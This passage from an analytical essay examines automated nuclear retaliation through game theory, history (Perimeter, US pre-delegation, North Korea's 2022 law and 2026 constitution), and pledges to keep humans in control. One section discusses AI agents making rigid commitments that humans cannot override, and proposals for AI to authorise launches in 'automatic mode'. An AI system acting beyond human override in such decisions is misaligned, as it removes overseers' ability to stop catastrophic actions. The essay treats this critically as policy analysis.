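If the other side binds itself with probability *c*, binding yourself is worth (1 − *c*) × 1 + *c* × (−10), or 1 − 11*c*. Staying free is worth (1 − *c*) × (−0.1) + *c* × (−1), or −0.1 − 0.9*c*. The two are equal when 10.1*c* = 1.1, so in the symmetric equilibrium each side binds itself about 10.9% of the time.

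Both sides bind themselves in 1.2% of games and are then certain to collide. Neither does in another 79.4%, and the ordinary game that follows ends in a collision one time in a hundred, which adds 0.8% of all games. Collisions therefore occur in about 2% of games, twice the rate without the commitment stage. Each side's expected payoff falls from −0.1 to about −0.2. Both would be better off if neither could commit, but if only one side publicly gave up the option, it would do even worse, because its opponent would bind itself and win.

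There are also two equilibria in which one side always binds itself and the other never does. Collisions never happen in either one, but each side prefers the equilibrium in which it wins, and nothing in the game determines which one will occur.

In a real crisis, each side has more than one chance to commit. Suppose that after each chance, both sides learn whether the other has committed, and that they play ordinary Chicken only if neither has committed by the end.

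| Chances to commit | Chance of collision | Each side's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | −0.10 |
| 1 | 2.0% | −0.20 |
| 2 | 2.9% | −0.29 |
| 5 | 5.4% | −0.54 |
| 10 | 8.0% | −0.80 |

As the number of chances to commit grows, the collision rate approaches 10% and the payoff approaches −1, which is what a side would get by handing over the island at the start. At that limit, the risk of war offsets everything either side could hope to gain from the contest. The pressure to commit is also greatest at the beginning, because a side that waits early on still has to survive the rest of the race. With ten chances, each side binds itself 16.4% of the time at the first and 10.9% at the last.

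A worse collision lowers these figures, but collisions still become more frequent as players get more chances to commit. If each player loses 1,000 in a collision, players of ordinary Chicken collide in one game in a million. With one chance to commit, they collide in two games in a million, and with ten chances, in about eleven.

### Seeing a commitment in time

In this model, two bound sides collide only because each chose without knowing the other's choice. Suppose instead that B chooses second and can see whether A has bound itself. If A has, B stays free and yields, losing 1 instead of 10. A expects this and binds itself every time. The collisions disappear, and the combined payoff rises from about −0.4 to 0.

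But A gains more than the total improvement, getting +1 while B gets −1 instead of the −0.2 it could expect when neither side could see. B would therefore rather not look. Schelling pointed out in 1956 that in bargaining by letter, a party known to be unable to receive messages may have an advantage, because news of the other's commitment cannot deter him from making his own. He has to be out of reach early enough for the opponent to take account of it. Schelling wrote that being out of town does not help if the other side has already committed itself to its threat when the messenger arrives.

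Looking harms B because A knows about it. If B spies without A suspecting it, A still binds itself only 10.9% of the time. B yields in those cases and binds itself in all the others, for an average payoff of about +0.78. A government therefore has reason to gather intelligence about its rival's commitments and to hide that it has done so.

This is a problem for any plan to prevent collisions by making automated systems visible. Visibility helps only if the side that sees a commitment has not yet made its own, and that side must then make the concession that avoids a collision. If both sides refuse to look so that they won't have to concede, both may commit and can again collide. Satellites and spies make it difficult for a modern government to claim ignorance, but it can get a similar result by committing early, before the other side has made a commitment it could see.

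### Why an override costs leverage

Once both sides have committed, the one that would find it harder to back out has the advantage. An override is therefore a weakness, because the opponent can put pressure on whoever is able to use it. Schelling gives the example of a house buyer who bets a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet, and threaten to accept $16,000 if the third party refuses. The commitment has only moved the negotiation to the third party, and it holds only if he is hard to reach or has no reason to concede.

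Businesses have long guarded against threats by making sure that nobody present can give in to them. Schelling mentions time locks on bank vaults and trucks with signs announcing that the driver does not control the alarm and lock. These devices protect the person at the scene, since a robber gains nothing by threatening someone who cannot open the door. An automated retaliation system without an override works the same way, except that even its owner cannot stop it from retaliating.

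The payoffs from Chicken show how reliable an override can be before the threat stops working. Suppose A's machine will enforce A's claim to the island unless A stops it, and B must decide whether to yield or stand firm. If B yields, it loses 1. If B stands firm, it gains 1 if A stops the machine and loses 10 otherwise. B will stand firm only if it thinks the probability that A will stop the machine is above 9/11, or about 82%. A can therefore keep its leverage with an override that works 80% of the time, but not with one that works 90% of the time.

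A threat to answer a nuclear attack can still deter B even if A's override is more reliable, because B keeps everything it has by respecting the threat. With the same payoffs, a retaliation chance above one in eleven deters B from attacking, so A's override can work up to about 91% of the time.

| How often A's override works | Does A's threat deter an attack? | Does it win the island? |
|---|---|---|
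| 80% | Yes | Yes |
| 90% | Yes | No |
| 95% | No | No |

The expected gains from a nuclear attack would rarely be as large as a tenth of the losses from retaliation, so a purely retaliatory system could deter an attack even with a very reliable override. The pressure to remove the override comes mostly from demands.

Rational leaders would always use a working override once they saw that the other side was standing firm, since they lose 1 by backing down and 10 in a collision. To make B yield, A therefore needs an override that might fail or come too late, or leaders who might refuse to use it. These same faults make the override poor protection against a false trigger.

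When both sides have activated machines with overrides, each has the same reason to remove its override first as it had to activate its machine first. The two sides are heading for conflict, and each hopes the other will stop its machine. If A destroys its override while B can still see this and respond, B has to stop its machine.

The risk of accidental war that a government would accept for this advantage depends on how bad a collision would be. If removing the override would turn the ordinary game of Chicken, worth −0.1, into certain victory, the benefit outweighs any added risk below 10%. If a collision has a payoff of −1,000, the limit falls to 0.1%. This calculation leaves out the damage an accident would do to the opponent, which the government may not count.

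### Rigid commitments by AI systems

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, apply this reasoning to AI agents acting for people, companies and states. They note that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that humans cannot intervene, which gives the people making them a reason to delegate more to AI. They list mistaken and overly rigid commitments as a separate danger, and warn that a race becomes possible if other actors can make incompatible commitments. The ability that makes an AI agent's threats believable could also support cooperation, because the agent could make valuable promises that people cannot keep reliably, such as a promise to erase private information after using it.

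Their main example is Perimeter, which they describe as an automated system that people would have had little chance to stop once it was triggered. Perimeter is a weak example of a rigid public threat, because it was secret and probably left the final decision to officers.

A second example, from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, bears more directly on overrides. An automated American missile-defence system shot down a British aircraft and killed both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system, but they trusted it. An override like this offers less safety than it seems to. It might reduce a state's leverage only slightly, because an opponent who knew how rarely operators intervene would not count on them to do so.

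Hammond and colleagues recommend keeping people involved in high-stakes decisions and studying AI agents that can renegotiate their commitments fairly when circumstances change. A state would probably resist the second idea, because an opponent who knows that a machine can renegotiate will wait for it to do so. Judging by the numbers above, this resistance would probably be strongest in a dispute over territory.

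### When commitments may fail

Schelling described these tactics in words, and economists later modeled them. According to *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011), the first model appeared in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982). In Crawford's model, two parties announce how much of a prize they want before either knows how much it would lose by backing down. If their demands conflict, each privately learns its own loss, which is either zero or more than the whole prize. A party facing the larger loss has to stand firm, and if both do, they get nothing.

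Dutta studied a close variant in which each party has probability *q* of facing the high cost. An equilibrium with a *q*² chance of conflict always exists, and if *q* is below one half, every equilibrium involves some risk of conflict. For example, when *q* is 30%, there is an equilibrium in which each party demands 65% of the prize. A party that doesn't face the high cost backs down, and if both back down, they split the prize equally. If both face the high cost, which happens 9% of the time, they end in conflict. Each party gets 45.5% of the prize on average, compared with 35% if it agreed to the other's demand at the outset.

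Here, rational parties end up in conflict even though both would prefer a compromise. Each tries to commit itself, unsure whether the commitment will hold, because it hopes to be the only one that cannot retreat.

In *Disagreement and Authority*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) found an even stronger tendency to conflict when commitments are easy to make and irrevocable. In the only symmetric equilibrium, the parties are very likely to disagree. In each of the two equilibria without randomisation, one party takes everything. They concluded that the alternative to conflict was a very unequal relationship in which one party has authority over the other.

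In the version published in 2008, attempts to commit can fail. According to Dutta, both parties demand the whole prize in this version. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the other, then with probability *q*² both succeed and the prize is lost. In the table, the parties are assumed to share the prize equally if both attempts fail.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance of conflict if both try | Average share if both try | Average share for a party that does not try while the other does |
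|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 49.5% | 45% |
| 50% | 25% | 37.5% | 25% |
| 90% | 81% | 9.5% | 5% |

Each party does better by trying to commit, whatever the other does, even though both would get 50% if neither tried. More reliable commitment devices make the result much worse for both.

This model overstates the danger for nuclear states in one respect. In the model, a party gets nothing whether it ends in conflict or surrenders everything, so it loses nothing by standing firm against an opponent who demands the whole prize. For nuclear states, war is much worse than surrendering an island. With the Chicken payoffs, both sides always try to commit only if attempts succeed less than 10.9% of the time. If commitment devices are more reliable than that, each side uses them less often, and with one chance to commit, the collision rate stays at about 2%. Fear of war limits the race, but only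 before the sides have bound themselves.

Greater rigidity does not always produce conflict. In Muthoo's *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (1996), each party first claims a share and can later revoke the claim at a cost. A party's equilibrium share rises with its own marginal cost of revoking, so the more rigid party gets more. But both parties know these costs, and Chlaß and Miettinen note that the outcome in models of this kind is efficient, meaning that none of the prize is wasted on a fight. Miettinen's survey *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information* (2022) finds that waste can become unavoidable when commitments are both costly to make and uncertain to succeed.

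Automated retaliation is expensive, and an opponent cannot inspect it well enough to know whether it would work or whether leaders could stop it. A state might build such a system to remove doubt about its resolve, but the opponent's uncertainty about the system can bring back the conditions for conflict.

Dutta found a reason for restraint when backing down can have a range of costs instead of being either free or impossible. If both parties learn these costs almost exactly before deciding whether to back down, a very large demand can backfire by leaving the opponent so little that backing down becomes unattractive, which strengthens the opponent's commitment. This effect prevents conflict entirely when both parties face the same uncertain cost. It can also prevent conflict when their costs are independent, if high costs are likely enough.

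This version fits ordinary diplomacy better than automated retaliation. A minister who retreats suffers political damage that depends on how far he retreats. A machine without an override makes retreat impossible, which is closer to Crawford's all-or-nothing penalties. Automation may therefore remove the gradual penalties that discourage extreme demands.

Commitments that wear off are less dangerous. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models bargainers whose commitments lapse at random times. The parties begin with incompatible offers, hold out until one commitment lapses, and then agree. The faster the commitments lapse, the more equal the terms. This gives both sides a reason to prefer commitments that expire, though each would like its own to expire last. The model assumes that the harm from holding out is delay, but a machine that launches missiles when troops land leaves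 no time for either commitment to lapse.

### Public pledges between states

A leader can also bind himself by making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. Political scientists call the penalty for breaking it an audience cost, and many have treated such promises as signals of how determined a leader is. *Public commitment in crisis bargaining* (Tarar and Leventoǧlu, 2009) showed that public commitments can also work as coercion, because they give a leader leverage even if both governments already know everything about each other and have nothing left to signal.

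A simplified example shows how this can lead to war. Two equally strong states dispute a territory worth 100 to each. In a war, each would have an even chance of winning the territory and would lose 10 from the fighting, so war is worth 40 to each. Both therefore prefer any division that gives each of them more than 40. Suppose A's leader publicly promises to get at least 60, and would lose 15 in domestic support if he settled for less. He now prefers war to any share below 55. B will still accept 45, so the promise has improved A's position.

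If B's leader makes the same promise, both need at least 55, and the territory is too small for that. They go to war even though each knows exactly what the other wants and how strong it is. With a penalty of 8, each needs only 48, so they can divide the territory equally. But both leaders then incur the penalty and end up with 42, when they would have had 50 if neither had made the promise. When both make it, war follows if the penalty is more than 10, the amount each side loses by fighting. Committing through an irrevocable machine is equivalent to setting an infinite penalty.

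Schelling noted that if both parties fear a stalemate of this kind, they may try to enforce an agreement on secrecy, since a promise cannot bind the party making it if nobody else hears it. Governments can do this by negotiating privately, but an automated threat works only if the opponent knows about it.

There is little evidence that leaders bind themselves in this way. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for the effects of audience costs in crises after 1945 and found hardly any, which agrees with Reiter's view that governments avoid binding themselves. This finding weakens the claim that states race to commit whenever they can, but it concerns speeches and domestic politics. A government that avoids promises because the public might misinterpret them could still be tempted by a device it can design itself.

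### How well the premises fit states

People often break the premise that agents ignore how their choices came about. A narrow consequentialist would accept any positive take-it-or-leave-it offer in a one-off game. Chlaß and Miettinen report that people are very likely to reject offers of 20% or less, even though they then get nothing. In their own experiment, the players receiving the offer mostly held out for only about half of the money, even when they alone could commit. Reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity fitted the results best.

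They also describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues with a less reassuring result. Proposers conceded more to credible commitments, as the race argument assumes. But learning about a proposer's commitment did not change what receivers committed to. If governments behaved like this, seeing a rival's commitment in time would not reliably prevent a collision.

Experiments with small sums of money are a poor guide to how cabinets would behave in a nuclear crisis. A government may accept an insulting offer that a player would reject when only a few euros are at stake, because rejection could destroy its country. An automated system also has only the sense of fairness its designers give it, and two design teams may give their systems different ones.

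Reputation weakens the third step of the argument, in which agents give in to credible threats. Kokotajlo accepts this for ordinary life, where even a narrow consequentialist will not hand over lunch money if doing so invites more bullying. In Chicken, suppose that standing firm once would cause a collision but end all later demands, while yielding would invite more. The collision is 9 points worse than yielding once, so standing firm is better only if yielding would bring more than nine further demands. If a collision loses 1,000 points, yielding would have to bring more than 999. A reputation for firmness is therefore worth defending in trade disputes and border incidents, but hardly worth a nuclear war, which might leave nobody to benefit from it.

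Repeated dealings also discourage the side making the threat, since other states can punish it later. If a side always incurred a penalty worth 0.55 for binding itself in the Chicken game, each side would bind itself half as often, and the collision rate would fall from 2% to about 1.2%. A penalty above 1.1, slightly more than the value of the island, would end the race. This supports the proposal by Schwartz and Horowitz to penalise states that automate nuclear launch, provided the penalties are large compared with what a state can gain by automating.

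But repetition does not guarantee fair or peaceful outcomes. Kokotajlo cites the folk theorem from game theory, which shows that patient players who meet repeatedly can settle into a very wide range of equilibria, including some in which one side regularly gets its way because both expect it to. A long relationship can also make parties less willing to concede. Schelling explained that a party may refuse to concede on one issue because the same opponent would then expect concessions on others. Policies of refusing to yield to early committers rely on similar reasoning.

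States with secure second-strike forces don't need to race to promise retaliation if attacked, because two states can hold such promises at the same time. A state that makes this promise ten years after its rival is as well protected as if it had gone first. Schelling observed that a threat to fight if attacked benefits both parties when it succeeds in deterring. In Kokotajlo's terms, the later state has to adapt only by not attacking, which it may never have wanted to do.

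The same forces are less help in the island dispute, because the two claims remain incompatible. The race argument therefore applies most strongly to states with conflicting demands, hidden commitments and few later dealings to worry about. A state whose leaders or missiles could be destroyed in a first strike may also hurry to automate its retaliation for fear of being unable to respond. It would have that reason even if its rival had no automated retaliation system.

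## Whether states have raced to automate retaliation

Two rival states can build similar retaliation systems within a few years of each other without either having reacted to the other. For a decision to count as part of a race, a state must automate or pre-delegate its retaliation because its rival has done so, or because it expects the rival to. (Pre-delegation means giving subordinates or machines authority in advance to use weapons in stated circumstances.) The alternative explanation is that each state fears a decapitation strike on its own account, and would want a backup whatever its rival had built. The two explanations lead to different expectations:

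| | Race | Fear of decapitation |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts the decision | The rival's commitment, or the expectation of one | The rival's ability to kill leaders or cut them off |
| Telling the rival | Essential, and the earlier the better | Useful but not essential, since a secret backup still works |
| What would remove the motive | The rival giving up its system | Safer leaders and communications |

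### American pre-delegation and command rockets

In May 1957 President Eisenhower authorised some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left them no time or no means to reach him. He approved the detailed instructions in December 1959. Kennedy kept the arrangement and Johnson renewed it in 1964. In 1968 Johnson's advisers objected to the requirement that commanders launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, even a conventional or accidental one. Johnson changed the instructions that October to allow a limited response.

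Eisenhower pre-delegated because he feared a surprise attack that would kill him or cut him off, and that danger grew as flight times fell. According to *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019), Soviet bombers needed hours to reach the United States, a land-based missile about 30 minutes and a submarine-launched missile about 15. He was not responding to a similar Soviet system, since Soviet leaders kept tight control of their warheads in the 1950s and Perimeter was almost three decades away. Washington also kept pre-delegation secret for decades, which would make no sense in a race, because a commitment cannot influence a rival who has never heard of it.

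The United States built command missiles similar to Perimeter's before the Soviet Union did. From 1963, the Emergency Rocket Communications System used rockets with radio transmitters to send a launch order if ground links failed. From 1967 to 1991, these rockets were Minuteman missiles based in Missouri. Horowitz notes that the American system for sending launch orders ran automatically only after a person had activated it. Crews who received the broadcast still had to launch their own missiles, whereas in the Soviet test of 1984 the SS-18 left its silo with no action by its crew. If either side copied the other's command missile, it was the Soviet Union, which would have copied a radio relay rather than a rule for deciding when to retaliate.

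One American device could detonate nuclear bombs without a person taking the final step. *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) describes a dead man's switch on early B-52 bombers, the Special Weapons Emergency Separation System. If enemy defences had incapacitated the crew, the switch would detonate the bombs once the aircraft fell below a set altitude. It was a response to Soviet air defences and was relevant only after someone had sent the bombers.

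The United States could not have responded to Perimeter in the mid-1980s, because American intelligence had not recognised what the 1984 test was. A state can also race against a system it only expects a rival to build, but there is little sign that this happened. Kahn, who had thought about such machines more than almost anyone, was sure in 1961 that neither superpower would build one.

It is less clear how Washington responded once it found out about Perimeter. Lowther and McGiffin wrote in 2019 that the United States used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not directly target the Soviet leadership. If so, it gave way instead of making a commitment of its own, like a driver in Chicken who swerves after seeing that the other has thrown out the steering wheel. But they do not say when this happened, and there was little time for it, since Perimeter went on duty in January 1985 and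 the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. Blair's public account came out in 1993.

### The call for an American dead hand

In 2019, Lowther and McGiffin argued that the United States might need an automated system. They worried that what they called attack-time compression might leave the president too little time to assess a warning, choose a response and send the order. Stealthy cruise missiles are hard to detect, and a hypersonic cruise missile might hit six minutes after launch. They proposed that the president choose responses in advance, and that artificial intelligence detect the attack, pick the approved response that fitted it and direct the forces. They stressed that this would go well beyond Perimeter, which they regarded as little more than a dead man's switch.

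They also set out three other ways to escape the problem:

- The United States could build forces able to absorb a surprise attack and respond later, for example by putting land-based missiles on roads and railways. This would mean a radical change to a modernisation plan that was already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years.
- It could improve its intelligence and strike first when an attack looked imminent.
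- It could place similar fast weapons near its adversaries' borders, in the hope that shared danger would bring them to negotiate.

Lowther and McGiffin objected to the first of these because it meant accepting many American deaths and perhaps the loss of the country's leaders. Automation has the same drawback, since launching American missiles doesn't stop incoming ones. A six-minute warning is a crisis if the president has to decide before impact, but it matters much less if the weapons and someone with authority to use them will survive the attack.

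The article quickly drew responses. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, described the proposal as giving AI control over the launch button, and O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, argued that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue". A reply published by CSIS conceded that the article might be right about the problem but rejected its solution, and noted that even the director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center was sceptical. Another reply, in War on the Rocks, called for a public debate better informed than the "Terminator GIFs and exasperated tweets" that had appeared so far.

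Lowther and McGiffin renewed their call in March 2024 and described the system in more detail. Soon after an election, the new president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and remind the president of his chosen response. In automatic mode, it would detect incoming weapons, find the closest scenario and authorise the chosen response itself. In a crisis, the president could switch from manual to automatic and tell the adversary about the switch.

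This is very close to the system that Belyakov recommended to his Communist Party colleagues in 1985. The American system would be more dangerous than Perimeter in one respect, because it would respond to weapons still in flight, so a false warning could be enough to start a war. Soviet command posts could not act alone until sensors had recorded nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. As a safeguard, Lowther and McGiffin would have several algorithms of different designs assess the same data, and would call in a person if the algorithms disagreed. That helps only if the algorithms make different mistakes, and faulty data of the kind that caused the American false alarms of June 1980 could mislead them all.

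Lowther and McGiffin's argument for an American dead hand rests on the speed and number of the other side's weapons, so it would be no weaker or stronger if Russia had never built Perimeter. Some of their language does suggest a call to join a race. They thought that Russia and China did not share American moral scruples, and in 2024 they warned that both were fortifying their command systems. They also wrote that year that Perimeter had given Soviet leaders confidence that they could retaliate even if they died, and that an American dead hand "would serve a similar purpose". No American government has taken up the idea.

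### North Korea's law of 2022

North Korea is the only state known to have put automatic nuclear retaliation into a published law, which it enacted on 8 September 2022. As quoted in the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, the law requires that if enemies attack and Kim's ability to command his nuclear weapons "is placed in danger", "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following an "operation plan decided in advance".

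"Automatically" could mean by a machine or by officers with standing orders, and the second is more likely. Officers carry out plans decided in advance, and the trigger also suits a person better than a computer. Perimeter's sensors were meant to detect a nuclear explosion, which is a definite physical event, whereas deciding whether a command system is in "danger" takes judgement. A conventional missile strike on a headquarters might count, and so might a commando raid or a cyberattack. There is no public evidence that North Korea has connected sensors to a launch channel, though that proves little about such a closed country.

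38 North's *Quick Take* (2026), an analysis of North Korea's latest constitution, supports this reading. It treats the provision as part of a plan to pass launch authority to the Nuclear Forces Command if Kim Jong Un and his inner circle come under attack. According to the analysis, such plans had probably existed for years before North Korea published them.

Standing orders can still be rigid. An officer who must launch "immediately" is in much the same position as Podvig's officer with the red light. A vague trigger also makes mistakes easier, because an officer who loses contact with Pyongyang during a conventional bombardment would have to judge whether the law covered this attack. Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive*, a Reuters report, cites analysts who thought delegating launch authority to lower commanders could raise the risk of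 a catastrophic miscalculation.

South Korea had given the North reason to fear for its leaders' safety. The South's strategy has three parts. Kill Chain is a plan to destroy the North's missiles before they can be launched. A missile defence system would try to intercept any that were launched. The third part, Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, announced in 2016, is a plan to strike the North's leadership if the North used nuclear weapons. South Korean and American forces had also simulated attacks on the leadership in joint exercises. According to the Reuters report, Kim cited Kill Chain as a sign that the situation was getting worse.

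The North builds missiles, the South plans to destroy them and kill the people who control them, and the North arranges for the missiles to launch anyway. The North feared decapitation and was trying to make an attack on its leaders pointless. It was not copying or forestalling a rival's automated system, because the South has no nuclear weapons and had not automated its retaliation. But the North did make a public commitment meant to change the other side's plans, which a race would also produce.

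### The constitution of 2026

In March 2026 North Korea's parliament revised the constitution. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* compares the old and new texts. The old Article 103 made the chairman of the State Affairs Commission (Kim Jong Un's main government post) supreme commander of the armed forces. Its replacement, Article 89, adds that he commands the nuclear forces and that he "may also delegate authority" to use them.

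South Korea released a copy of North Korea's revised constitution in May, and North Korea published its own in November. Reddy (2026) found in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* that the November text confirmed the earlier reports. Before then, the constitution had not been online since March 2024, according to Cole (2026) in *North Korea drops new constitution*.

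Some coverage exaggerated the change. The News' *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* presented the sentence about automatic strikes as a revision, but the same words were in the 2022 law. The new article is weaker than the old provision in one way, because it permits Kim to delegate and does not order anyone to launch. 38 North concludes that it probably publicises existing plans without changing them.

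On 28 February 2026 Israel, with American support, killed Iran's supreme leader and about 40 senior military officials. Andrei Lankov, a historian in Seoul quoted by The News, called the attack "the wake-up call". Bulin, in *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, also mentions the American capture of Venezuela's president on 3 January. The timing fits, since the North Korean parliament met on 23 March, but 38 North thinks the new text combines amendments from several sessions going back to 2021. The attack on Iran may explain why Kim wanted the clause in the constitution, but it can't explain where the policy came from, because the law was already three and a half years old. In either case, Kim was concerned about other states' ability to kill leaders, and neither Israel nor the United States had needed an automated retaliation system to do that.

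### Pledges to keep humans in control

If the major nuclear powers were racing to automate retaliation, they should be reluctant to promise not to. Several have promised something of the kind. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, collects most of the wording:

| Date | Who | Content | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | France, Britain and the United States | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to decisions on nuclear use | Joint statement |
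| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | "The need to maintain human control" over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Summit statement |
| December 2024 | US Congress, in section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 | AI must not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions | Statement of policy in law |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly, resolution 80/23 | Urges nuclear states to publish policies under which AI-assisted command systems will not start nuclear use by themselves | Not binding |
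| 2026 | Russia | Human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" | Report to a treaty conference |
| 2026 | United States | A human "in the loop" in all cases | Report to a treaty conference |

These statements show that open support for automated launch is rare, but most governments gave up very little by making them. AI Frontiers argues that Biden and Xi agreed so easily because neither would have considered letting AI decide on a launch. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (Ford, 2026) makes the same point, calling the summit statement "low-hanging fruit". Ford, who once ran the State Department's arms control work, can think of only one counterexample, Perimeter, though he would not put anything past the North Koreans. Despite what Biden and Xi agreed, he also sees some logic in letting machines target the enemy's remaining weapons once all-out war has begun, because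 the aim would then be to destroy them as fast as possible.

The pledges also leave room for considerable automation. A rule about artificial intelligence may not cover a simple circuit that counts explosions. A promise of human control does not rule out pre-delegation, since an officer with standing orders is human. Russia's statement refers to oversight by the country's highest leadership, and a leader who chose automatic mode at Kosvinsky Kamen could claim to have exercised that oversight. The American law looks stricter because it calls for human action when the president's decision is carried out, which Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode would lack. Even so, a strained reading of the law might count switching to automatic mode as the human action.

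Little has happened since to tighten any of this. An early American draft of a declaration on military AI contained a sentence about human control of nuclear weapons, but the published version, which some sixty countries later endorsed, does not. The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) observes that there are still no agreed definitions or means of holding anyone to account, and that the nuclear powers have not held sustained talks on how to put the principle into practice. Shanahan (2025), the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, is more hopeful. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, he treats the summit statement as evidence of a growing international consensus.

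Meanwhile, AI is now used in work that supports the decision to retaliate. The head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that AI was now integral to the command's mission, for analysing large streams of data. Kimball worries that officials under stress may trust such analysis over their own judgement. That could make a human decision nearly automatic without anyone breaking a pledge to keep humans in control.

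### Weak forces or rival machines

Horowitz links risky automation to weak second-strike forces, a connection that does not depend on what a rival has automated. A state confident it could retaliate has less to gain from a fast but unreliable system. He expects vulnerable nuclear powers "such as North Korea or even Pakistan" to be more tempted by such systems than the United States is. He also expects them to be less willing to sign an agreement on human control, because a government that fears decapitation may think an automatic trigger is worth the risk.

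North Korea fits this account well, except that its arsenal is growing. *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han 2026) gives an estimate of 60 to 100 weapons, with material for another 7 to 18 each year. This growth ought to make Kim more confident and less interested in automatic strikes, yet he has written delegation into the constitution. This may be because more missiles do not protect the person who orders their use. Suppose there is a 90% chance that some missiles would survive a first strike, and a 20% chance that someone with authority to launch them would. If the two are independent, the chance of retaliation is 18%. Adding enough missiles to raise the 90% to 99% would increase the chance of retaliation only to about 20%, while standing orders that raised the 20% to 80% would increase it to 72%.

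The same distinction helps explain American policy. Eisenhower had a large nuclear force but could not be sure of surviving to use it, so he delegated the authority to use it. Later presidents had submarines that an enemy could not easily find and several ways of sending them orders, and they showed no interest in a dead hand. Perimeter was a response to the same danger that had worried Eisenhower.

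Russia fits the theory less well. It has a large and varied arsenal, yet it has spent heavily on the bunker at Kosvinsky Kamen. Horowitz can also point to Russia's weakness against the United States in conventional forces, which may make it lean on nuclear weapons earlier in a war, and to the possibility that autocrats who distrust their soldiers prefer machines. These additions are reasonable but make the theory harder to test, because North Korea and Russia are both autocracies with stronger conventional opponents. Pakistan would be a better test of the main claim. Kimball writes that India attacked infrastructure linked to nuclear weapons during the two countries' 2025 war, which should have made Pakistan's leaders more anxious, but there is no public sign that they have automated anything. Horowitz calls the matter an empirical question and expects evidence over the next few years.

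His argument about autocrats also fits North Korea poorly. A ruler who fears a coup has good reason not to let officers launch nuclear weapons without him, and automating retaliation would solve that problem. Kim seems to have chosen to rely on officers anyway. According to Bulin, he appoints the members of the Nuclear Forces Command. That may give him enough control, or he may distrust North Korean software more than he distrusts his generals.

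On this record, fear of losing the leadership explains automation and pre-delegation far better than rivalry over commitments does. There is no known case of a government automating or pre-delegating because its rival had. The record is incomplete, however, because the most important systems were secret and planners may have had motives that their governments never published. A rival's technology can also push a state towards automation indirectly. Horowitz describes how AI might help one side track the other's submarines and mobile launchers, or speed up conventional war until leaders fear losing before they can decide anything. A state in that position might automate its retaliation even if humans still made all of its rival's launch decisions.

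The theory of commitment would also roughly predict the absence of a race between systems of this kind. American pre-delegation, Perimeter and the North Korean provision were all plans for responding to an attack, so no state had much to gain by being first. In War on the Rocks, Schwartz and Horowitz similarly distinguish defensive systems like Dead Hand from an automated threat that protects a conquest, as in their Estonian scenario. No state is known to have tried to protect a conquest this way, so there is no historical evidence of how a rival would respond.

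## How two committed systems can lock into a war neither wants

Two states can each build an automated retaliation system without racing each other, because fear of losing its leaders is reason enough for either state. The danger then depends on how the two systems react to each other. Lock-in occurs when two commitments together produce a conflict that neither side can any longer stop. It can result from a clash between deliberate commitments, or from a misunderstanding, a fault or a trick, even when neither government wants to fight.

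### Incompatible demands

States A and B both claim an island that has a single flagpole, which can hold only one flag. A switches on a machine that will launch missiles at B on Friday at noon unless satellite pictures show A's flag on the pole. B hasn't heard about this and switches on a machine that will launch missiles at A at the same time unless the pictures show B's flag. Neither machine has an override. On Friday at least one of them will launch, even if every sensor works and both computers follow their instructions.

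The war became unavoidable when the second machine was switched on, perhaps weeks before it began. Both governments could spend those weeks knowing when the war would start and wanting to prevent it. Their best hope would be to get around their own machines, for instance by putting up a second flagpole.

The other routes to lock-in need only systems that respond to attacks, which are much closer to what states have actually built.

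### Different ideas of what counts as an attack

Suppose A's machine responds to nuclear explosions on A's territory. B's machine responds to the loss of three warning radars within an hour, because B's planners expect a nuclear attack to begin by blinding them. The two states fight a border war with ordinary weapons, and A's air force bombs three radars to protect its pilots. B's machine launches. A's machine then detects nuclear explosions and launches too. Each machine has responded to what its owner defined as an attack, but A never knew that B's definition included the loss of radars.

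*False Alarms, True Dangers?*, Barrett's 2016 study for the American research organisation RAND, describes a similar hypothetical misunderstanding between governments. Russian and NATO troops clash in Ukraine, and NATO aircraft attack Russian command posts in the region. Russia's leaders conclude that NATO is trying to remove their option of using nuclear weapons there, and they regard such an attempt as grounds for a nuclear response. NATO's planners did not foresee this interpretation when they ordered the raids.

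Russia's published rules leave room for such mistakes. Podvig (2025) writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that the 2024 version of Russia's nuclear doctrine allows nuclear use once Russia has reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, missiles and other weapons. The doctrine does not explicitly require those weapons to be nuclear. It also leaves unclear whether the attack must threaten Russia's sovereignty or territory, an ambiguity Podvig thinks is most likely deliberate.

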